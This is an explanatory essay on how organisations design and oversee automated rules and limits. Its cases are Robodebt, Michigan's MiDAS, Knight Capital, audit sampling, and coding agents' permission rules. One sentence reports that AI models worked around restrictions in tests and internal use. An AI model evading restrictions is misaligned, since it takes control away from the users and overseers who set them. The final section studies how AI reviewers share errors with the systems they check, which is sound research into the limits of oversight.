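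Developers planned the work with the agent, asking it for a design, questioning its choices and correcting the plan before it wrote any code. They divided large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the most difficult part themselves. However, they rarely watched an agent while it worked. One developer found that redirecting an agent that had gone wrong didn't help, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

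The hardest part was deciding how much to specify. One developer gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent given that description might write a program that always stops at T, when the developer wanted one that handles a stop of any length. The insurer's rule writers would have the same problem if they described last month's fraud so exactly that their rule caught nothing else.

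Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, but a much larger dataset shows a similar division of work, with users mostly deciding the aim and leaving the steps to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. The agent took about ten actions per request.

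People who knew the subject were more often successful when directing the agent. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success, with evidence such as a passed test, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Expertise meant knowledge of the problem more than of programming. An accountant who had never used the programming language could count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which accounting rules its program had to follow. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and precise directions counted as a sign of expertise. The result therefore shows that precise direction and success go together, but not how much one causes the other.

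### When a rule is cheaper than judging cases

Writing and testing a limit costs money before the limit is applied to any case. In *Rules versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compares precise rules, such as a ban on driving above 55 miles an hour, with vaguer standards, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, which leaves courts to decide what counts as excessive. He observes that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same kind of case comes up often.

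A simple version of the argument needs four quantities. *N* is the number of cases that the rule will decide before it needs replacing, and *r* is the cost of having a person judge one case. *F* is the fixed cost of writing and testing the rule. Since a general rule will fit some cases badly, *m* is the average extra harm per case from bad fit. Judging every case costs *Nr*, and using the rule costs *F* + *Nm*, so the rule is cheaper when:

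*N*(*r* − *m*) > *F*

Suppose the insurer spends €5 to have a person decide a claim, compared with the €4 assumed earlier for checking one. A rule would cost €200,000 to write and test, and would cause €1 of extra harm per claim. It would therefore save €4 on each claim it decides and pay for itself after 50,000 claims.

The insurer receives that many claims in five days. But a separate rule for electric scooters would take nearly seven years to recover its cost if the insurer received only 20 such claims a day, and the rule would probably be out of date by then. An organisation with a few common types of case and many rare ones should therefore write rules for the common ones and leave the rare ones to people.

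At the other extreme, brokers can spread the cost of their limits over a very large number of orders. The SEC estimated that a typical broker would spend $16,000 on equipment and software to comply with the market access rule and $20,500 a year to maintain them, plus staff time. One firm thought suitable systems would cost more than $2 million a year. Even at $2 million, a broker that sends a million orders every trading day would pay less than a cent per order.

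The value of *m* is the hardest to estimate. It should measure how much more the rule's mistakes cost per claim than those of the people who would otherwise decide. If people's mistakes cost €1 more per claim than the rule's, *m* is −€1 and the insurer recovers its money after about 33,000 claims. If *m* is more than €5, the insurer never recovers its money.

An average also doesn't show who bears the harm. An *m* of €1 could mean that every customer loses €1, or that one in 10,000 loses €10,000. The formula gives the same result for both, but in the second case the insurer would seriously harm one customer every day. The insurer could keep the rule and still have people review the claims where a mistake would cost a customer that much.

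### Discretion moves to the people who design the system

Once a rule replaces case-by-case judgement, its writers make choices that used to belong to clerks. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe this shift in two Dutch public services. They call officials who deal with citizens in person and have real freedom to decide *street-level bureaucrats*, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky. Student grants once depended on such officials:

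| Period | How the Dutch authorities decided on student grants | Type of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mid-1960s | An official who often knew the student judged each case | Street-level |
| Early 1980s | A computer proposed a decision and an official accepted or rejected it | Moving towards screen-level |
| From 1986 | Staff typed in the forms and the computer decided | Screen-level |
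| From the late 1990s | Students and other agencies supplied the data electronically, and staff maintained the system | Moving towards system-level |

The old system could be arbitrary. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree. Officials might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A computer that receives no information about cars or sewing can't base a decision on them. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported the decision-making.

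Traffic fines show how automation can remove useful discretion. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded the offence and a computer issued a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. A person looked at the case only if the driver appealed, and few did.

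Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion moved to the system designers, legal staff and computer experts who turned the law into software. These people had to define vague terms and decide how to connect one agency's data to another's. For student grants, they also chose a method of calculating travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Because they wrote the general rule, their choice affected every student it covered, not just those whose cases were handled by one official who misread the law.

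Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of cases under detailed laws, and their two cases from one country can't show that every office will develop in the same way. They expect automation to advance fastest where a law already has the form "if this, then that", and more slowly where officials must weigh competing interests. Kaplow's argument also supports this expectation, since a rule costs less to write when the law has already settled the details, and that cost is recovered sooner when there are many cases.

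At the insurer, a clerk who is too quick to declare cars beyond repair can affect at most the 96 customers whose claims they decide each day. A designer who sets the software's definition of "beyond repair" affects every customer whose car might meet it, and may see the choice as a technical detail. The insurer should therefore treat that definition like any other limit, testing it before it takes effect and naming an owner who understands damaged cars.

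## How rules and limits fail

An insurer can test its definition of "beyond repair", make someone responsible for it and still harm its customers. The definition may be wrong. It may be right but missing from one of the places where the software writes off cars. It may be so loose that almost any car fits it, or it may omit a kind of damage nobody thought of. Governments, a broker and the users of a coding agent have all made mistakes like these.

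### A wrong rule repeats its error

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a faulty calculation to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures from employers often covered a whole year.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software checked for unreported income. It spread a person's annual earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the software flagged the person as having hidden income, and they could try to prove otherwise. If they didn't, the department demanded part of the benefit back.

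Suppose a student earned A$26,000 from a job that lasted half the year, and claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. The software would assign the student an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 without work. A student who had reported every dollar correctly would appear to have hidden A$13,000. The calculation is right only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't.

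In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the ministry responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Yet the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging, and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal. Senior approval gives little protection against a wrong rule if nobody tells the people approving it what the rule does.

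A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, later established the scale of the error. According to its overview, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department's own count showed that 99,404 people had debts based on averaging by January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that an average could not by itself prove a debt. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. Some of these people may have owed something, but the department had not established how much.

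The US state of Michigan made nearly the same mistake between October 2013 and August 2015. Its software, MiDAS, spread a person's earnings for a three-month period evenly across the weeks, according to the ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst.* (vLex). Someone who lost a job halfway through the period and then claimed unemployment benefit would therefore appear to have been working while claiming.

Michigan's software also accused people of fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 cases, and that 93% of the findings the state reviewed were wrong. A court gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

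In both places the software worked as programmed, and an anomaly detector would not have flagged errors this common.

### A limit is missing where it is needed

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a program that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

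Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could now run without stopping.

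In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. The eighth started Power Peg and kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. Knight made more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second, from 212 customer orders.

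Knight's controls were in the wrong places. It checked orders before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the router. By the end, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and had a short position of about $3.15 billion in others, meaning that it had sold more of those shares than it owned.

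The market access rule already required brokers to block orders that would take them over a capital threshold. Knight had assessed its compliance the year before, mostly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, which can't reveal a missing control. Leveson's method, which starts from the loss, would have been more likely to lead Knight to ask what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

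Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data to generate real price quotes. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

More warnings came on the morning of the failure, when an internal system began emailing staff at about 8:01. The 97 emails named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Trading opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. Nobody acted, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the loss by monitoring these emails or by having a second person check the installation. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

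### A rule allows too much

Users of a coding agent can create a similar gap by writing a rule that is too broad. When Claude Code asks before running a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), a user can write an "allow rule" that lets commands of that kind run without approval. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule by hand, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

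Many of these rules permitted almost anything. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command to an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever program it receives. An agent with unrestricted use of Python can delete a folder or send its contents to a stranger with a few lines of code, even if the user never allowed the ordinary command for deleting files.

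Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, which seems more likely, nearly everyone with a rule had a very broad one. If they are shares only of users with a rule, about half did. The figures also don't measure how often agents did damage under these rules.

People write overly broad rules to avoid interruptions. A user who is tired of approving Python commands could allow a single test program, but the agent would soon ask to run another. Allowing all of Python stops these requests immediately, while the harm may never come. But the rule names a tool, when the user cares about what the agent does with it. The insurer would make the same mistake if it set its software to pay any bill from an approved garage, with no limit on the amount. A good test of a rule is to look for the most harmful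 thing it would permit, as well as the things its writer had in mind.

Anthropic's automated check ignores very broad rules, but they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Telling the agent to be careful would be a weaker safeguard than an enforced limit, because Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had worked around restrictions in tests and internal use.

### Nobody foresaw the case

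The designers of Robodebt and MiDAS had to decide what the software should do when somebody didn't reply. Robodebt used the average. Under Michigan's MiDAS, failing to return a questionnaire led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

People fail to reply for many reasons. Robodebt looked back several years, so the department wrote to addresses people might have left long ago. Some former claimants no longer checked the online account where a notice might arrive, and others didn't understand what the department wanted. The designers could have foreseen this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots. The Royal Commission described the rules as having "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

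The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a general account of this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). His *law of requisite variety* applies to regulators, meaning anything meant to keep a process on target, such as a thermostat or a claims department. "Variety" is the number of different states something can be in. According to the law, a regulator's responses need enough variety to match that of the disturbances it faces.

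The simplest version assumes that no response gives the same result in two different situations. Each response can produce the result the regulator wants in only one situation, so a regulator with *R* responses can handle at most *R* situations. If there are *D* situations, at least *D*/*R* different results will occur, whatever the regulator chooses. Suppose an insurance customer might fail to answer a letter for six reasons, each needing a different response. Software that can only refuse the claim or send a reminder can deal properly with at most two of them.

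The law doesn't prove that rules can't cope with a complicated world, though people sometimes cite it as proof. One response often suits thousands of situations. The insurer can pay for almost every cracked windscreen in the same way, although no two cracks are identical. A short rule can also produce many different responses. "Pay the repair bill minus the customer's excess" gives a different payment for every bill.

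The law of requisite variety also doesn't show that people do better than software. A clerk who may only accept or reject the computer's answer has two responses, the same as a program with two outputs, while a clerk who may also phone the customer, wait a week or split the payment has more. Besides having enough responses, a person or program must know which situation it is dealing with. Robodebt's software could have left people alone, but it had no record of what they had earned each fortnight, so it couldn't tell whom to leave alone.

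Under Ashby's law, the variety a control needs depends on its goal. A rule for deciding claims needs a lot of variety because it has to get each kind of claim right, whereas a limit needs less because it only has to keep losses within an acceptable range. The insurer's cap of €20,000 a day per bank account restricts the damage from frauds that nobody has imagined, because the payment system can stop the money without identifying the fraud. The insurer should therefore rely on its limits for protection against the unforeseen, rather than on adding more clauses to its decision rules. It can't use Ashby's law to estimate how much it still fails to foresee.

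### Whether a caseworker would have stopped it

After failures like these, critics often want a person with the power to override the machine. Australia had such people before Robodebt. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't explain the discrepancy, required the employer to provide more specific payment details. An officer who checked the case of the student with the half-year job this way would have seen that there was no debt.

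At full scale, Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the officers had reviewed in a year. Reviewing each one as before would have taken roughly 52 times as much work, and the government wanted the scheme to save money.

Having a person involved was also not enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff still relied on the employer's figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. The online version that followed had "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts, according to the Royal Commission, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's account that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided.

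When staff at Centrelink, the government's welfare service, objected, managers told them "over and over" that the system was working as intended, Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. One employee who passed on customers' complaints received a formal caution, and the department stopped her from serving people with debt problems, according to InDaily's *Centrelink staffer and client last two witnesses at robodebt royal commission* (2023). A caseworker could have stopped individual false debts, but only with access to the evidence, time to examine it and permission to depart from the rule.

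Michigan's records allow a rough comparison between fraud cases that a computer decided alone and about 28,000 in which staff had some part. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports on the first 14,454 staff-involved cases that the agency reviewed. The agency reversed 47.5% of them, about half the error rate the state had found in the computer-only cases.

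Staff may have prevented many false accusations, but the cases they handled could have differed from the others from the start. Even with staff involved, nearly half the findings were reversed. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals, or about a third of all the cases reviewed, so staff often failed to correct the errors this rule caused. Some of these people may not have been innocent, since the agency reversed such cases unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages.

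Michigan's staff did more good by complaining about the system than by correcting its decisions. The agency's director switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 because staff had warned that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The system had by then been running for nearly two years. An agency lawyer also testified to having recommended, without success, against the rules for deciding fraud.

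At Knight, a caseworker who approved each customer's order would have approved all 212, because nothing was wrong with them. The fault came later, when trades were happening far too fast for anyone to judge them individually. If the losses built up evenly, a person with the authority to disconnect the router could have saved about $400 million by doing so after five minutes.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well. This made the problem worse, as Bainbridge's account of operators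 who take over in a crisis would suggest.

By contrast, the users who wrote the allow rules could already refuse any command, and they used that authority to stop being asked. Adding another person to approve commands might not help, because that person could also want fewer prompts.

Caseworkers are most useful when a case doesn't fit the rules, because they can do things that nobody programmed. For example, a caseworker who gets no reply to a letter can look for a newer address. But they can only help if the software detects that the case doesn't fit and passes it on. Robodebt's software had a rule for people who didn't reply, so it didn't pass their cases on.

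### How defenders of rules reply

Someone who prefers rules could accept all of this and blame bad management of the rules. They could also argue that a wrong rule is easier to correct than many separate misjudgements. Robodebt used the same calculation throughout, so the government could identify the debts that depended on it and cancel them together. If a hundred clerks had each misread the law differently, somebody would have had to reopen every file. This is a good argument about money, but the Royal Commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money, and a refund can't repair that harm.

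**Staged introduction.** An organisation can try a new rule on a few cases before applying it to everyone. Robodebt had a pilot, and later a limited release that ended with about 1,000 people, but the department began the full programme without properly evaluating the pilot. The pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

Knight also installed its new code in stages, a few servers at a time over several days. But the trading programme that would use the code didn't begin until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't show how the servers would handle its orders. A trial is useful only if it includes realistic cases and somebody is required to look at the results before the next stage.

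The insurer could apply its new definition of "beyond repair" to 300 cars while experienced assessors judged the same cars separately. If the assessors found no mistakes, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%. It could still miss a rare mistake with serious consequences.

Averaging annual income across fortnights is reasonable for someone with steady pay. The Solicitor-General's advice did not rule it out where other evidence showed that a person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over the period. A rule limited to those people would have been far more accurate, but it would also have produced far fewer debts. The expected savings from Australia's Robodebt scheme depended on reviewing 866,857 discrepancies with as little human work as possible. Narrow rules leave more cases for people to decide, and an organisation has to be willing to pay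 for that work.

**Expiry dates.** If Knight had required unused code to be renewed every year, somebody would have had to retest or delete Power Peg long before 2012. An allow rule for a coding agent could also expire at the end of the day's work. Expiring a permission makes the system do less, so it is safer than expiring a limit, which may let the system do more. The insurer's payment cap should stay in force until its owner replaces it, even if its revision date has passed.

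Renewal can also become a formality. The Australian government twice extended Robodebt to cover more tax years, even though the department had never properly evaluated the pilot.

People harmed by a bad rule need a way to appeal the decisions made about them without waiting for the rule to change. Robodebt's targets could appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. The department complied in those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. Appealing was also difficult because the notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt.

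The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving anyone affected by an automated decision a clear path to review, explaining the process in plain language, and giving independent experts access to the rules. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

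Appeals can't help when the damage is done in 45 minutes, as at Knight. They work best when the organisation can wait for the result. The Royal Commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency generally not collect a debt while somebody is disputing it, and the insurer could do the same when a customer disputes an automated demand for repayment.

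## How the people who set the rules find out that they are failing

A customer who disputes a repayment demand alerts the insurer to one wrong decision. If staff correct only that decision, the software will repeat the mistake, as Robodebt did after tribunals had cancelled some of its debts. To prevent this, somebody has to report the case to the people who wrote the rule.

Under oversight by design, the people who set the rules don't judge individual decisions, so they don't come across errors in their ordinary work. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that organisations must keep reassessing the operating ranges they set for an AI system, because experience may show that the ranges were wrong. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats steering an AI agent beforehand and auditing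 its work afterwards as separate practices, each necessary but limited.

Rule writers can learn about errors from five sources:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | How common an error is, even if nobody has complained | Rare errors, unless the sample is very large |
| Planted test cases | How many known errors a reviewer or flag catches | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
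| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt someone who notices and objects | Errors in the customer's favour, and people who don't object |
| Incident reports | Faults that staff notice | Faults that look normal, or that staff keep to themselves |
| Overall statistics | Large or sudden changes | Small, steady errors and errors that cancel out |

### How many claims an auditor has to read

If an error affects a share *p* of decisions, a randomly chosen decision is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, that probability must be no more than 5%, which gives:

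*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

Auditors also overlook errors. If they recognise only 60% of them, 0.6*p* replaces *p*.

| Share of claims with the error | Claims affected a day | Claims to audit, if auditors recognise every error | Claims to audit, if they recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | 4,992 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | 49,928 |

One auditor who reads 96 claims a day needs 52 working days to get through 4,992, and in that time the software mishandles about 520 claims. Five auditors would finish in just over ten days, after about 104 mishandled claims, with the same total hours of reading. An insurer that plans to audit a fixed number of claims after changing a rule should therefore audit them as early as possible.

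Finding an error once is much easier than measuring how common it is. If auditors find one error in 2,995 claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 12 days to 19 a day.

### Which claims to read

Auditing only the 538 flagged claims, which the insurer already pays people to read, cannot establish the flag's hit rate, the share of all wrong claims that it catches. A careful audit would find the 40 wrong claims among them, but its results would be the same whether the software had made ten errors among the other 9,462 claims or 100. The hit rate would be 80% with ten errors and 29% with 100.

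To tell the difference, auditors have to read unflagged claims, where errors are scarce. A sample of 2,995 would contain about three errors. From so few, the insurer could conclude only that the flag misses between two and 28 errors a day, or that it catches between 59% and 95% of them. That range is wide for 250 hours of reading, but auditors couldn't narrow it by reading only flagged claims.

Auditors can use their time better by reading a larger share of the claims where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 10,000 daily claims are for serious injuries. An auditor who picks 96 claims at random will see about one of them a day, and would need more than 300 working days for a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of injury claims. If the auditor reads 48 injury claims and 48 others each day, the same search takes just over six days. However, an error confined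 to ordinary claims then takes twice as long to find.

The insurer must then correct for the uneven sample. Over ten days, the auditor might find 24 errors in 480 injury claims and two in 480 others. Adding these up gives an error rate of 2.7%. But the insurer handles 100 injury claims and 9,900 others a day. At error rates of 5% and 0.42%, that means about five errors a day in injury claims and 41 in the others, so the true overall rate is nearer 0.46%.

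### Audits of food benefits

The United States audits a large random sample of cases in SNAP, its food assistance programme. States review about 50,000 cases a year and the Department of Agriculture checks about half of them again, according to the department's web page *SNAP Quality Control*. Reviewers interview the household and verify its circumstances through other sources, so they can find errors that aren't visible in the file.

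The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) requires separate samples of active and negative SNAP cases. Separate samples matter because a sample of people who receive benefits can't include anyone the state wrongly turned away. The published payment error rate still leaves out denied applications, according to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026). USDA (2026) reports a rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for the 2025 financial year. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they can't cancel out.

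States have also found ways to improve their audit results without making better decisions. They review their own cases first, and for years they could earn bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones. The USDA Office of Inspector General visited eight states and found that all of them had used consultants or committees to argue errors away (*FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate*, 2015). In one case, a reviewer found that a household had received $164 too much. A committee then averaged the household's child support over a longer period and looked for unreported childcare costs, which reduced the error to $84.

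Reported error rates fell by an average of 55% in the seven states that hired consultants. The agency that runs SNAP objected that the inspector general had not documented other possible causes. After adjusting for the national trend, the fall is still 52%, and the auditors found no evidence that better training or computer systems explained it. USDA (2018) suspended the error rates for 2015 and 2016 while it examined every state's audit system.

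The bias came from rechecking only the claims that the first reviewer had marked as errors, which can lower the error count but never raise it. The insurer can still check its auditors, but it should recheck a random selection of the claims they passed as well as those they failed, and the department whose software is under audit shouldn't do the checking.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

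Random audits can't measure how well people detect something that almost never occurs. Airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. Planted test cases can also keep reviewers alert.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from weaker ones. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, reached 0.7 after roughly 100 images per screener, which is enough for a first indication. If a low score has consequences for the screener, they advise a reliability of at least 0.8, which took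 214 images on average.

Screeners who noticed more planted images also did better on a harder test, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But they caught only 79% of these items, a lower rate than for the planted images, so an airport can't take the score on planted images as the share of real weapons it would stop.

One reason may be that some planted images look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, deliberately including extra images that screeners had missed. After correcting for this, they found that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners may also come to recognise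 images they have seen before. At Buser's airport the average score rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity.

The insurer could use planted claims to test its assumption that reviewers catch 60% of errors. At the 85 planted claims a day considered earlier, each of its six reviewers would see 100 in about seven working days, enough to measure a 60% hit rate to within ten percentage points. The insurer could also send test claims through the software to see whether it flags them. But it can't plant examples of a kind of fraud that nobody there has imagined. Similarly, Buser and colleagues recommend keeping the covert tests because planted images test only the reading of X-rays and not, for example, searches by hand.

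### Appeals, reports and averages

People affected by an insurer's decision often know something its auditors don't, and they check the decision at no cost to the insurer. But few of them object. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers refused about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals in 2024 under American health plans sold on HealthCare.gov, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of them, or 0.3%. In a 2023 survey, only 40% of insured people believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent expert.

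Suppose 25 of the hypothetical insurer's 50 daily errors leave the customer worse off and the other 25 favour the customer. If the customers left worse off appealed at the same rate, the insurer would receive one justified appeal about every 13 days. It would not hear about the errors in customers' favour.

The outcomes of appeals are a poor guide to the decisions that nobody appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, private health plans for Americans on the public Medicare programme, refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and that 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some succeed because they supply a document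 that was missing the first time, so the success rate does not mean that four-fifths of all refusals were wrong.

A random audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for the US health department, gives a very different figure. Its reviewers examined a sample of 250 such refusals from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approved. More than eight in ten appeals also succeeded that year. The audit can estimate how common wrong refusals were because it included people who never appealed. It covered only refusals, so it can't show how often the plans wrongly approved something.

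Appeals are more useful for finding out what kinds of error exist. Even a single appeal can expose a bad rule if someone records which rule produced the decision. The marketplace insurers often don't report that much detail, and the most common reason they report for refusing a claim is "other", at 36%.

One advantage of incident reports is that staff may see a pattern across many customers, which is how Michigan's staff helped to stop its automatic fraud findings. But only people who see cases can report them, and the insurer's six reviewers see only flagged claims. Somebody must also read the reports, and Knight Capital's emails went unread.

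Overall statistics cover every decision but hide most of the detail. Marketplace insurers refused 19% of in-network claims on average, but individual insurers' rates ranged from 3% to 36%. Texas was close to the national average, yet rates among its insurers ranged from 12% to 36%. If the hypothetical insurer pays out €10 million a day and underpays ten customers by €500 each, that day's total falls by 0.05%, which nobody would notice. Breaking the figures down by rule, region and type of claim helps, but only if someone looks at the results. According to KFF, the US government has not yet used the marketplace data to oversee insurers.

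### AI reviewers that make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 of the insurer's claims, including those the flag passes over. How many errors it would find depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the software. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases that two systems both get wrong:

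shared errors = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two systems' error rates and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If one system is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. At worst, both are wrong in 5% of cases, and comparing them reveals none of the more accurate system's errors.

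Suppose the insurer's AI reviewer decides afresh whether to pay or refuse each claim and is wrong 5% of the time. The software is wrong on 50 claims a day.

| Correlation between errors | Software errors the reviewer repeats | Software errors it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 47.5 (95%) |
| 0.1 | 18 | 32 (64%) |
| 0.2 | 33 | 17 (34%) |

When errors are rare, even a weak correlation makes the review much less effective. In every row, the reviewer also disagrees with between 460 and 500 correct decisions, so a disagreement works like a second flag, and people would still have to check which decisions were wrong.

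Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend.

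Adding reviewers helps less than one would expect if they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), nine votes with that correlation carry as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Overall, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. People disagree about many of the sentence pairs, so the panel might do better on plain questions of fact.

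Using a model from another company is a common precaution, but it may achieve little. In one of Gorbett's tests, based on the models' internal states, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in a second version of the test it rose slightly. Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model.

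Today's best models make fewer mistakes than most of the models in these experiments, so they can have fewer mistakes in common. But if their remaining mistakes are more alike, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, a second model will catch a smaller proportion of them.

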